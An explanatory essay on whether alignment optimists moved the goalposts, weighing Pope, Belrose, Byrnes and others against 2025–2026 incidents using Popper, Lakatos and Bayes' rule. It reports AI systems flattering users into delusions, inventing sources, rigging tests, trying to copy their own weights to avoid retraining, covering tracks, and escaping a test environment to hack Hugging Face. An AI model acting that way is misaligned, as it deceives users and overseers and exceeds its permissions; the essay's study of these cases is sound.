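# Have AI alignment optimists moved the goalposts? The dispute over sycophancy, reward hacking and misbehaving agents

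## What is the accusation, and against whom is it made?

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. People in the field have disagreed for years about how hard this is. Alignment pessimists think it is very hard and that failure with a highly capable system would probably be catastrophic. Alignment optimists have argued in public that aligning or controlling AI is easy, likely by default, or clearly on course to be solved. The strongest of these claims is "alignment by default", the idea that ordinary training and commercial pressure will produce aligned systems without any special breakthrough, though people dispute the term's exact meaning.

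Since the spring of 2025, chatbots have flattered users into delusions, coding agents have cheated on their own tests, and models under evaluation at OpenAI have broken into another company's servers. Critics say optimists have relabelled these failures as small product faults. That would be moving the goalposts, which means changing what would count against a claim after the evidence is in, without saying so.

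Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, made one of the bluntest written versions of the accusation in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026). He recalled an old assurance that an AI would have common sense and would follow the spirit of a request as well as its letter. "The 'alignment by default' crowd was arguing this is what AI would do," he wrote. Instead, OpenAI's models had escaped a closed test environment to steal the answers to an exam he thought they would have done very well on anyway.

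Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known alignment pessimist, had made a related argument about ChatGPT a year earlier. In June 2025 the New York Times reported on users whom the chatbot had drawn into delusions. Yudkowsky told the paper that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane looks like "an additional monthly user" (reproduced in Longreads, 2025). That comment criticized business incentives and did not mention optimists. *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, does address them. It argues that ChatGPT will readily affirm that inflaming a psychosis is wrong, and can describe the kind of talk that would do it, but then talks that way with a vulnerable user. A model can therefore know what good conduct is without being motivated to follow it, and the supplement calls it a "false hope" that AIs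 will just naturally end up with humanlike values. It also grants that companies will probably get this particular symptom under control, but predicts that other odd behavior will appear elsewhere.

Neither text answers a particular person, but an exchange from May 2025 comes closer. OpenAI's model o3 had been inventing sources and claiming to have looked things up when it had not. Mowshowitz thought this probably came from ordinary training pressure, because claims of having checked the documents had gone along with success and the model therefore kept making them. By his account, a commentator who posts as lumpenspace found it obvious that this "has nothing to do with alignment". Mowshowitz disagreed, though he said he was not panicking about any of it and was thoroughly confused about how lumpenspace thought these systems worked. The exchange shows a disagreement about what a failure means,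 but it does not necessarily show that anyone moved the goalposts.

### What an accuser has to show

In full, the accusation has three steps:

1. **Prediction.** A person said in public that alignment was easy or would come by default.
2. **Failure.** Something then happened that the claim should have made unlikely.
3. **Dismissal.** The same person called it a minor bug and conceded nothing.

An accuser has to show all three steps, in order, for a named person. Much of the bad temper in this dispute comes from people who show one step and assume the other two.

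Dismissals of these failures are easy to find. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed OpenAI's explanation of what had gone wrong with a flattering version of ChatGPT, likening it to a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". After the 2026 break-in, Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, called the affair a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Both remarks fit the product-bug reading, on which a failure is an ordinary engineering or release mistake and is little evidence of how hard alignment is. They may be wrong, but a person who never promised that alignment would be easy isn't moving the goalposts by making them, and neither remark includes such a promise.

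Predictions explicit enough to support the accusation are rarer. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso made one in a late 2025 essay, *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, which argues that alignment with developers' intent "is basically happening". But the strength of this prediction depends on what "default" means. One reader who commented on the essay put the chance of alignment by default at about 40 percent, and took "default" to mean hundreds of very smart people working day and night on existing techniques. That is a much weaker prediction than alignment without effort.

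The failure also has to be one that the prediction covered. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made this point against people on his own side. According to Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models in the break-in no alignment training. If so, their conduct would not be evidence that such training fails. Alexander found the reminder useful but noted that Shlegeris's suspicion was still a guess.

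### The terms of the dispute

Alignment is easiest to see when a task goes badly. Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a new feature and the agent gets stuck. An aligned agent reports this, while a misaligned one leaves the hard function empty and says that everything works.

In reinforcement learning (RL), developers give a model prompts, score what it produces, and adjust it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This sometimes produces habits nobody wanted. In one minor case that Alexander mentions in an earlier post, *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would silently use a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5 percent of unrelated queries, apparently because training had somehow rewarded calculator use.

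Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. For example, a coding agent told to work until all the tests pass may disable the failing tests instead of fixing the program.

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their own interests. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays an example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. One of the replies was "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

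In an agentic test, a model uses tools over many steps, often in a staged scenario, and the testers examine what it did as well as what it said. In ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running when its models escaped, the model is given a known software flaw and told to use only that flaw to break into a practice system.

### The failures, in order

- **April 2025:** Users catch OpenAI's new o3 inventing sources, while users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the rival company Anthropic, complain of code rigged to pass its tests.
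- **25 April 2025:** OpenAI updates GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and soon withdraws the update because, as *AI-Induced Psychosis* recounts, it flatters users and validates their doubts and anger.
- **May 2025:** Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4, led to believe in a test that a hostile actor would retrain it, tried to copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model; Casey Newton recalls the case in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026).
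- **June 2025:** The New York Times describes ChatGPT users who fell into delusions, among them a man whom police shot dead.
- **November 2025:** Anthropic's own figures show Claude Opus 4.5 cheating on impossible coding tasks 35 percent of the time despite an instruction not to, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of Garriga-Alonso's essay.
- **Spring 2026:** Anthropic's Claude Mythos comes upon an answer key during a test, and a tool for reading its internal states shows it working out how to cover its tracks, according to Alexander.
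- **April 2026:** Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that, on difficult tasks, sometimes delete files or use access keys they should leave alone.
- **9–13 July 2026:** OpenAI models start trying to escape their test environment, and two days later attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets; the dates are from Mowshowitz's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* (2026).
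- **21 July 2026:** OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible, in what Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports the company called an "unprecedented cyber incident".
- **28 July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that the models had also compromised accounts on other services, a disclosure that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) took up in a letter about the company's safeguards.

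Some of these events happened to ordinary customers, and others happened in scenarios that testers had built to provoke bad behavior. The July break-in may not be evidence against a claim about how chatbots treat their users, nor the flattery against a claim about autonomous agents.

### Who the optimists are

Critics use "optimist" for people who agree on little. Independent researchers are the ones who have made technical claims specific enough for a failure to contradict. Garriga-Alonso, for example, wrote that today's models are "really nice and somewhat naive", and that as companies apply more RL, the models just get better at following what developers intend. The essay opens with the caveat that its author is not fully convinced, and it invites criticism.

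One reader soon replied that models lied to him or her daily, for example by making up quotations, and supplied a PDF on which ChatGPT had done so. Another participant repeated the request. The free version of ChatGPT said it could not read the file, and the paid version produced a short quotation, but from memory. "Sounds like a hallucination/reliability issue," this participant wrote. An accuser who quoted only that sentence could fairly call it dismissive but would misreport the exchange, because the participant then grudgingly conceded that hallucinations are misaligned lies "of a kind", perhaps hard to remove, and that the example had changed his or her view a bit.

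Laboratory staff are harder to classify, because many of them think well of current models but are pessimistic about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), for example, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but says in the same passage that he remains very worried about alignment in the future. It would be a mistake to count him as an optimist based on the first remark alone. Nor did staff at the big companies all respond defensively to the July break-in. Micah Carroll of OpenAI said that if this did not convince people that misalignment would be a key concern, he did not know what would.

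Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, sounded less alarmed in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. Tyler John had asked whether the best case was that OpenAI had told the model to do whatever a good score required, which would make the episode a human error. Krier agreed that, at best, an unrestricted model had followed its instructions. Mowshowitz replied that following instructions regardless of consequences is the most classic misalignment scenario. He has a point that such obedience counts as misalignment, but Krier was answering a question about the best case, and nothing in the exchange shows that he had earlier promised this sort of thing would not happen.

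Investors and officials who oppose regulation are making a different argument. David Sacks, a technology investor whom President Trump made his AI and crypto czar, wrote in August 2025 that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Fortune (August 2025) summarized his post as arguing that humanity was still firmly in charge, that fears for jobs were overblown, and that no uncontrollable superintelligence had appeared. By January 2026 he was calling AI pessimism a "self-inflicted injury" on America's part, in remarks that Fortune (January 2026) placed in the context of the race with China. A flattering chatbot doesn't directly contradict any of these claims. Sacks may be wrong about policy or premature about superintelligence, but he isn't making a claim about what training does to a model's goals.

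Another group is mistakenly included among the accused. In Platformer, Newton complains about Bluesky users who dismissed the July break-in. Some called it a marketing stunt, while others said that software has no intentions or that the models had merely absorbed hacker stories from their training data. Newton calls these people AI denialists and is right that their arguments are poor, but they are not alignment optimists, since someone who thinks the whole thing is hype has not predicted that powerful AI will behave well.

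### Named exchanges and general impressions

As written, most of the accusation rests on general impressions. Fortune (July 2026) reports that earlier warnings were "often shrugged off as hypothetical or alarmist" but does not say by whom. Alexander attributes to unnamed "objectors" the view that language models have no goals, only predict the next word, and will be nice if told to imitate somebody nice. Mowshowitz does not say who is in his "crowd", and the Yudkowsky and Soares supplement attributes the false hope to "AI researchers" in general. These impressions may well be accurate, since people did say such things. But nobody can check whether an unnamed crowd has been consistent, because the members who made the predictions and the members who later shrugged may be different people.

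The few named exchanges involve lumpenspace, Krier and the economist Tyler Cowen. Alexander criticized Cowen for taking comfort from how little harm the July break-in did. He compared this to a patient who learns of an early cancer, notices only a mild cough, and concludes that cancer is not so bad. The comparison shows why Cowen's inference is bad, but in none of the three cases does the critic cite an earlier statement in which the person said that alignment would be easy.

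Garriga-Alonso did make the prediction in print, but his essay appeared months after GPT-4o's flattery and o3's invented sources. Those incidents cannot have refuted his forecast, though they can count as evidence he should have weighed more heavily. An accuser who wants a failure that came after the forecast has to look to 2026, above all to the break-in at Hugging Face.

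## What did the optimists predict before the failures?

Before April 2025, the optimists with detailed technical arguments made their boldest claims about extinction, takeover and secret plotting. A chatbot that flatters users or cheats on a coding test doesn't directly contradict those claims, but such failures could more easily challenge some of the optimists' premises. In 2023 the researcher Quintin Pope also claimed that each new OpenAI assistant had been better aligned than the last, and he saw no strong reason for that to change suddenly.

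Pope and Nora Belrose made the fullest case in "AI is easy to control", an essay published on the AI Optimists website in late 2023. Critics answered within days. Steven Byrnes quoted and disputed the essay at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), and Belrose replied underneath. Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, was curter in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), and Pope replied to him there. These exchanges are as useful as the essay itself because Belrose and Pope had to spell out what they meant.

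### The arguments for easy control

Belrose and Pope wrote repeatedly that AIs are "white boxes", while human brains are "black boxes". Soares took this as a claim about understanding, and objected that having a model's weights is far from knowing what goes on inside it. Pope replied that Soares had misread them and that the claim was about training. A parent who wants to change a child's behavior can only set examples, hand out rewards and punishments, and hope they work. AI developers use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each of a model's billions of weights would affect its score, then adjusts all the weights to improve that score. Developers can do this without understanding how the model works.

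Belrose and Pope wrote that if an AI is secretly planning to kill you, "gradient descent will notice this and make it ...". They argued that the planning uses circuitry that could otherwise improve the model's score, so training would remove the planning and reuse the circuitry. If they are right, an elaborate hostile plan that does not improve the model's score should rarely survive training.

But the same mechanism strengthens any bad behavior that does raise the score. If raters like flattery, or if a coding test passes a program that cheats, gradient descent will make flattery and cheating more common, with the same precision that Belrose and Pope admired. So the argument doesn't show that sycophancy or reward hacking is unlikely, and it is a reason to expect them wherever the scoring is faulty.

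Byrnes doubted the argument even for hidden plans, because people can harbor a secret desire for years without acting on it, and their brains don't necessarily erase it. Belrose asked how anyone knows that brains don't erase such desires, and why anyone would expect the human reward system to erase all of them. A model that scores well as part of its plan is a harder case for the optimists, because gradient descent then finds nothing to correct. Pope had separately argued that such models are unlikely because networks favor short chains of computation. A short chain can sit at many depths in the network, while a chain that uses every layer can sit at only one. A model that has to consult a hidden goal and then work out how to please its trainers needs a longer chain than a model that simply does the task.

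Belrose and Pope also relied on developers' control over everything a model sees. Developers can put it through huge numbers of simulated situations and reset its memory each time, so that it can't adapt to the testing. Belrose added that they can cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in plain language, or roll it back to an earlier state. It would therefore be surprising if seriously dangerous behavior first appeared after release with no warning in tests. It would be less surprising if a company skipped the tests or misread them. Byrnes made the broader point that people can fail to use an easy technical solution even if one exists. Soares thought that a capable AI would find ways to tell real opportunities from simulated ones, in which case its good conduct in simulation would prove little.

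Belrose and Pope used the word "control" in an unusual way, counting a user's control of a model as well as its developer's. They denied that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, show AIs to be hard to control, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". The developer controlled the model first, and then the user did. Pope had earlier compared this to ping-pong, where nobody concludes from a rally that the ball has an inner tendency to turn around. The researcher Sam Marks, commenting under Byrnes's post, was not persuaded. He argued that the developer had failed, because it wanted a model that would never say racist things whatever the input, and a little pressure produces a model that does.

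Marks is right if alignment means doing what developers intend. Under the looser meaning, a chatbot that a user has talked into something still counts as aligned, because a person is directing it. But even that meaning excludes an agent that breaks out of a test environment without being asked to.

Belrose and Pope also argued that it would be easy to give AI our values, which would help if control fell short. They reasoned that almost everyone in a society understands its basic values, and children pick them up within a few years, so the values can't be very complex and an AI should learn them early. Having learned morality first, it would want to stay moral as it became more powerful. Soares thought this confused knowing people's values with caring about them. He wrote that an AI will of course be able to work out what people want, but it won't care by default. Pope denied confusing the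 two. He claimed that human values are easy for a model to absorb and to connect to its decisions, so as models improve, we get an aligned AI before we get one that could destroy civilization by itself.

That claim is about the order of events, and the failures of 2025 and 2026 don't contradict it, since none of the models involved could destroy civilization. Its premise that values connect easily to decisions is easier to challenge. If the premise is right, a model that can explain why an action is wrong should seldom take it. Yudkowsky and Soares later described ChatGPT treating vulnerable users in ways it could explain were wrong. A few such cases don't refute the premise, because people also do things they know are wrong, but frequent cases would.

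### What a 1 percent estimate can absorb

Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent and called it "a tail risk worth considering". Byrnes did not think anyone who considered the question carefully could put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover that low. He expected that even if the technical problem had an easy solution, somebody seeking money or fame, or just curious to see what it would do, would build an AI that badly wants something to happen.

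"AI Is Easy to Control" argued that even superhuman AI would remain more controllable than people, because each generation of controllable AIs could help to control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter under Byrnes's post, agreed that this would work if each generation really aligned its successor. But he thought developers might manage only enough monitoring and auditing to get useful work out of a model without trusting it. The process could then fail, because every model smarter than people might behave well until it reached tasks that no human could easily check, and then turn on its overseers. Greenblatt thought an estimate below 1 percent was too optimistic without a fuller account of superhuman models.

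A low estimate can take in a lot of bad news before it stops being low. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the ratio of two likelihoods:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

A probability of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99. If some failure is three times as likely in a world headed for extinction as in a world that isn't, seeing it changes the odds to 3 to 99 and raises the estimate to about 3 percent. If the failure is ten times as likely, the estimate rises to about 9 percent. Belrose and Pope could therefore take every failure since 2025 seriously and still be optimists, but if they agreed that the failures were likelier in a world headed for extinction, they would have to raise their estimate.

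### Pope's advice on rewards

Pope had made some of these arguments earlier in 2023, in a long reply to a podcast on which Yudkowsky said AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance of doom at around 5 percent. Yudkowsky had argued that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another, and one of his examples was ice cream. Evolution shaped people to want foods that helped them survive and have children, such as honey and cooked gazelle. When ice cream came along, people liked it better than anything their ancestors had eaten.

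Pope thought the comparison treated two different experiments as one. Each person's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are separately trained systems, and it is no surprise that they want different things. An AI that developers train once and then release is a single system in a new setting, and Pope expected its behavior to shift less.

He also attributed the craving to reward circuits that evolution built to respond to food like ice cream. When someone eats ice cream, the circuits fire and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out. Without the reward, he argued, the craving never forms. For AI, he wrote, the answer is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", and he added, "That's all it would take".

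Pope added that he was not calling this easy. Modern RL often relies on a reward function learned from examples, and its creators don't know exactly what it rewards.

With that caveat, the advice is a conditional claim rather than a prediction, since it describes what happens if developers reward only good conduct. When a company rewards a coding agent for passing tests and the agent rigs the tests, the developers haven't met that condition, so the failure doesn't refute Pope's statement. But the statement doesn't show that alignment is easy. That would also require developers to be able to tell good conduct from bad when they give rewards, and reward hacking is evidence that they often can't.

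Optimists who respond to a failure by saying "they rewarded the wrong thing" are repeating a position from 2023, so critics can't fairly accuse them of inventing it after the fact. Critics can still complain that this answer fits almost any failure and didn't help anyone predict which ones to expect.

Pope did make a narrower claim, that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximizing that objective. Alex Turner had made a similar argument about reward in 2022. Pope compared training to water, which runs downhill but doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower still. A model that schemed to raise its own score would therefore be stronger evidence against his view than one that stumbled on a shortcut.

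In September 2023 he went further, in an essay about AI and the concentration of power. He listed OpenAI's assistants from text-davinci-001 to GPT-4, wrote that each had been more robustly aligned than the one before, and saw no strong reason to expect "this trend to reverse suddenly". A new model that lied or cheated more than its predecessor would count against this prediction, although one bad release might be an exception and "suddenly" leaves room for a slow decline. In the comments he added that even simple alignment methods would most likely work on superhuman models. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more common.

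One reader of that essay suggested that an AI agent could escape. Developers build agents out of language models and ordinary Python code, the reader wrote, so an agent would have many places to probe for bugs, and a routine misconfiguration or an unpatched flaw might be enough to let it out. Pope answered, much as he had about ice cream, that developers who don't want an AI that is able and inclined to escape shouldn't train it on data that makes it so.

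Almost three years later, OpenAI's models did get out, during a test of how well they could break into systems. Breaking in and getting out take the same skill, so a company that wants its models to be good at breaking in can't follow the first half of Pope's advice. It has to rely entirely on the second half, the model's inclinations.

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Pope also wrote that if you mostly think the evidence points to alignment being easy, as he did, then learning that you are wrong about something should make you think alignment is harder than you had thought. Critics can judge Pope by this standard, since he accepted it.

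### The disavowal that Byrnes asked for

Byrnes worried more specifically that much of the essay would not apply to the kind of AI he expected. As he understood them, Belrose and Pope expected developers to keep making AI much as they had made the chatbots of 2023, by training a model to predict human text and then fine-tuning it. Byrnes expected something closer to a brain: a system that learns by RL, plans with a model of the world, and keeps changing its own weights as it thinks. Developers can reset a chatbot and repeat an experiment exactly. But if a system learns from everything it does, even reading the morning newspaper changes it, and earlier experiments may no longer apply.

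Byrnes found many of the optimistic claims fairly plausible for AI trained like the chatbots of 2023. He added that he also found the pessimists plausible when he read them on the same subject.

So in December 2023 Byrnes proposed that Belrose and Pope state clearly that they would disavow the essay if developers came to train the most powerful AI in a meaningfully different way. He later clarified that this would not mean conceding that AI is difficult to control. They could still argue that the new kind of AI was easy to control, but they would have to write a new essay. If they were sure that training methods wouldn't change, they would lose nothing by agreeing.

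Belrose replied, "I flatly deny that our arguments depend on AGI being anything like an LLM." AGI means AI with general, roughly human abilities, and an LLM is a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. Belrose said the arguments hold in a very wide range of cases, basically whenever developers align a system with white-box optimization and don't just prompt it or offer it incentives. In Belrose's view, continual learning made little difference because developers could include it in their experiments.

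This refusal became important because companies have been applying more RL, as Garriga-Alonso noted in 2025. Belrose had already turned down a critic's offer of the defense that the essay was only about an earlier, gentler kind of training. Companies still train their models by gradient descent, so on Belrose's account the arguments ought to apply to o3 and to the models that attacked Hugging Face. Turning down that defense is some evidence that Belrose wasn't planning to move the goalposts.

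Belrose had not consulted Pope, the other author, and was not speaking for him. But Pope had written earlier in the year that new capabilities usually work well with existing alignment techniques and that he expected this to continue, which comes close to the same commitment.

Another participant in the discussion also answered no to Byrnes's question, with a commercial argument that resembles what people now call alignment by default. A company that loses control of its AI suffers severe losses itself, so it has a strong incentive to find safe methods. The commenter thought this incentive might already make the problem of AIs that hide their aims solvable by default. The argument is strongest where misbehavior costs the company money. It is weaker for flattery, which users may enjoy and come back for, as Yudkowsky's remark about the "additional monthly user" suggests.

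### What Marks accepted and what he doubted

Marks originally wrote his note as a response to Belrose and Pope, then posted it under Byrnes's article. He accepted much of Belrose and Pope's case. He agreed that developers have advantages that parents lack, including access to the network's internals, better control over its inputs and rewards, and an easier time doing research. He also agreed that evolution is a misleading analogy for many parts of the problem, and that AI systems, like people, pick up drives that differ from what their training strictly rewards. He thought it should not be difficult for an AI to imitate human value judgments faithfully.

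Marks's doubts began with the difference between looking good to a rater and being good. Suppose a person presses a thumbs-up button during training whenever an answer pleases them. A model that tries to make the person happy would earn exactly the same rewards as one that tries to get the button pressed, and Marks saw no obvious reason for a model to settle on the first goal. He worried about models that slip subtle errors past their overseers to get an undeserved score, or that tamper with the sensors their overseers rely on. Even if human values are easy to learn, that does not help if the rewards consistently favor something else.

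Marks thought these habits might emerge suddenly as models grew. Training can reward a trick only once the model is capable enough to do it, and a model can't form a goal around a button until it knows the button exists. Pope's trend of steady improvement from one assistant to the next is weak evidence about models that can cheat well, because it comes from models that could not yet do so.

In 2023, then, a critic had described the mechanism of reward hacking quite accurately. But Marks most feared systems much smarter than the smartest humans, and he was "very optimistic about remaining safe" with language models below that level. One of Belrose and Pope's more careful critics therefore shared some of their confidence about present-day models, which is relevant when counting those models' failures against them.

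### An optimist who expected sycophancy

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue from early 2024, the hopeful Simplicia argues about alignment with the gloomy Doomimir, and the two continue in character in the comments. Simplicia states the optimistic position on sycophancy more explicitly than Belrose or Pope do. But she is fictional and admits at one point that her whole story is probably wrong, so it would be unfair to treat her lines as anyone's settled forecast.

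"I certainly expect some amount of sycophancy," she said in the comments. Adjusting a model toward what its raters want to hear makes it more inclined to say those things. She called this a problem but doubted it was fatal. A model that spontaneously threatened or bribed its raters would frighten her much more.

Her reason lies in how RLHF works. Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text, and then adjust it to maximize something like

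average rating − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old model's, and β sets how heavily the developers penalize that movement. The penalty is much larger for making a very rare kind of answer common than for making a common kind more common. To use invented numbers, if flattering answers go from 30 percent of the total to 60 percent, the divergence is about 0.2. If threats go from one answer in a million to 60 percent, it is about 7.6, roughly forty times as much. On this account, training can produce flattery much more easily than threats.

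Simplicia pointed to a 2020 experiment in which Stiennon and colleagues varied this penalty for a model that wrote summaries. As the penalty shrank, the automatic rater's scores kept rising, while people liked the summaries more at first and then less and less. Doomimir replied that people were still the judges, so the experiment could not reveal mistakes that people fail to notice. For example, he said, raters have no time to check citations and detailed ones sound good, so the model ends up inventing a lot of them. About a year later, users caught o3 inventing sources, and Mowshowitz suspected a similar cause.

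Simplicia's remark about sycophancy was not a very daring forecast, because it only predicted that a known habit would persist. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* had already reported sycophancy in assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in October 2023. It also found that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, as do the automatic raters that developers train on people's choices.

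Someone who said in early 2024 that sycophancy was likely and tolerable did not move the goalposts by saying the same in 2025. But they may not have meant "some amount" to include users falling into delusions.

The sycophancy findings count more heavily against another of Simplicia's hopes, that biased human ratings might cause only a small loss of performance. Networks can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty randomly assigned labels for every correct one, as long as the right label is still slightly more common than the most common wrong one. In the dialogue she wonders why biased ratings should do more harm. The comparison fails where raters actually prefer the flattering answer, because their errors then push in the same direction and collecting more ratings from the same people won't cancel them out.

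Simplicia and Doomimir also argue about a game-playing agent. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right rather than to fetch the coin. Simplicia points out that the cause is obvious and that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training runs fixes the problem. Doomimir asks whether she could have named that failure in advance. His question applies equally to Pope's advice about rewards, because an explanation that always comes afterwards is of little use to a developer who has to get a powerful system right beforehand.

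Simplicia accepted a kind of limit that Belrose had refused. She was hopeful about language models because most of their abilities seemed to come from predicting text, with only a little RL on top. She said she would be "very nervous" if developers were going to produce powerful general systems with RL alone. As companies use more RL, her optimism applies to less of what they build. Someone who agreed with her in 2024 could be much more worried by 2026 without having changed position.

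### The claims side by side

| Person | Date | Claim | Scope | Did it rule out sycophancy, reward hacking or rule-breaking by agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | Early 2023 | To avoid bad behavior, don't reward AIs for bad actions | AI that developers train with rewards | No. It is a condition, and Pope said that meeting it was not easy |
| Pope | September 2023 | Each OpenAI assistant was more robustly aligned than the last, with no strong reason to expect a sudden reversal | Successive assistants | None outright, but a clear rise in any of them from one model to the next would count against it |
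| Pope | September 2023 | Simple methods such as RLHF will most likely work even on superhuman models | Present and future models | None by name, but persistent rule-breaking after such training would count against it |
| Belrose and Pope | Late 2023 | AI will stay more controllable than people; extinction risk is about 1 percent | All AI for the foreseeable future, including superhuman AI | Not sycophancy or reward hacking; it made unprompted escapes by agents unlikely |
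| Belrose | December 2023 | The arguments do not depend on AI resembling a language model | Any AI that developers align by white-box optimization | None, but it extended the essay's claims to agents with heavy RL training |
| Pope | December 2023 | We will get an aligned AI before one that could destroy civilization by itself | The order in which abilities and values arrive | No |
| Marks (a critic) | December 2023 | "Very optimistic about remaining safe" | Language models not much smarter than the smartest humans | No. He described reward hacking as a danger |
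| Simplicia (a character) | Early 2024 | Expect some sycophancy; threats or bribes to raters would be far more alarming | Language models with light RL training | It predicted sycophancy and did not rule out ordinary cheating or rule-breaking |

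## When does reinterpreting a failure count as moving the goalposts?

People sometimes have good reasons to reinterpret a failed prediction. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws seemed to require. They kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet had to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher approved of this reinterpretation because the added assumption produced a new prediction that could have failed.

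Popper used Marxism as his bad example. Marxists had predicted that revolution would come first in the most developed economies. When it came in less developed countries, they found explanations but made no new predictions that could fail. Philosophers call this an ad hoc rescue. Popper wrote in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) that people can always save a theory this way, but that doing so lowers or destroys its scientific status. He wanted people to agree, before testing a theory, on which observations would refute it.

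Imre Lakatos, who taught in Popper's department at the London School of Economics, thought this was too strict. Scientists have "thick skins", he said in *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), and don't abandon a theory just because some facts contradict it. For decades astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted in a way Newton's laws couldn't explain. They kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one, and Lakatos thought they were right to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts.

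Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes. A programme is a series of theories that share a core and differ in the assumptions around it. It is progressive if each new version predicts something surprising and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if it makes no such predictions or they keep failing. Lakatos did not expect quick verdicts, since a programme may need decades to succeed. He also said that sticking to a degenerating programme is not dishonest as long as its supporters keep its record public.

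By that standard, optimists may keep their view after bad news, and may even change their theory, as long as they admit what they changed.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can draw these lines. *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2022) concludes that the term "ad hoc" is unhelpful, because scientists apply it by taste and later data can reverse the judgment. That warning is fair for theories, since nobody knows yet which explanations of AI failures will be confirmed, as the Neptune hypothesis was. But accusing a person of moving the goalposts also depends on who said what and when, which anyone can check now.

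### Four tests

An accuser should ask four questions:

1. Did the person say something, on a known date before the failure, that made the failure unlikely?
2. Did the same person also make the later excuse?
3. Had the person already drawn the distinction that now saves the claim?
4. Does the person's new account make a fresh prediction that could fail?

The accusation is strongest when the answers are yes, yes, no and no.

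Many accusations fail on the first question because people often make claims too vague to be wrong. "Alignment will probably go fine", for example, is compatible with almost any incident short of a catastrophe. Popper complained of soothsayers who make their predictions vague on purpose.

People who claim that events have proved them right face the same difficulty. In the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (2025), a reader asked whether anyone had predicted that major companies would keep releasing blatantly misaligned models. Neither the reader nor two chatbots could name anyone. The best candidate in the replies was a 2023 talk in which Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said that a model threatening its users for a good rating was not far off, and that he doubted people would give up on language models if it happened. His statement has a known date and is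 quite close to what followed, but it is less specific than the prediction the reader wanted.

It matters whether the same person made both claims, because a group can look inconsistent when none of its members is. A critic can still say that the optimists' ideas are in trouble, since Lakatos judged research programmes rather than individuals. If optimists as a group need a new explanation for every new failure, their programme may be degenerating even though each of them is honest.

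*The Hypothesis That Saves the Day* (Boudry, 2013) explains why it matters when a person first drew a distinction. Boudry imagines an astrologer whose forecast, based on a client's date of birth, turns out wrong. The astrologer then says that the stars at conception mattered instead. Conception is hard to date, so this explanation could excuse any failure, and the astrologer never brings it up when a forecast succeeds.

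The distinction between chatbots with a little RL and agents with a lot of it could be used in the same way. Simplicia, the optimist in the 2024 dialogue, made this distinction long before o3, so someone who agreed with her then can fairly appeal to it now. Belrose, who rejected it in 2023, can't fairly do so, and neither can anyone who cited well-behaved RL agents as evidence for optimism until those agents began to cheat.

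A new explanation that risks being proved wrong is respectable even if it then fails. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the two astronomers who had predicted Neptune, applied the same idea to Mercury and proposed an unseen planet called Vulcan. He wasn't moving the goalposts, even though he was wrong. According to Boudry, astronomers soon dropped Vulcan, mainly because nobody could explain why such a planet would be invisible from Earth.

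Similarly, "they rewarded the wrong thing" is more than an excuse if the speaker also predicts that correcting the reward will stop the misbehavior, even on tasks that weren't used in training. If the misbehavior continues after the correction, that is evidence against the speaker's explanation.

### The accusation in numbers

Bayes' rule makes the charge more precise. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an optimist gives odds of 4 to 1 that alignment is easy, which is a credence of 80 percent. Before a new model comes out, the optimist judges that a certain failure has a probability of 0.3 if alignment is easy and 0.9 if it is hard. The failure then happens:

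4/1 × 0.3/0.9 = 4/3

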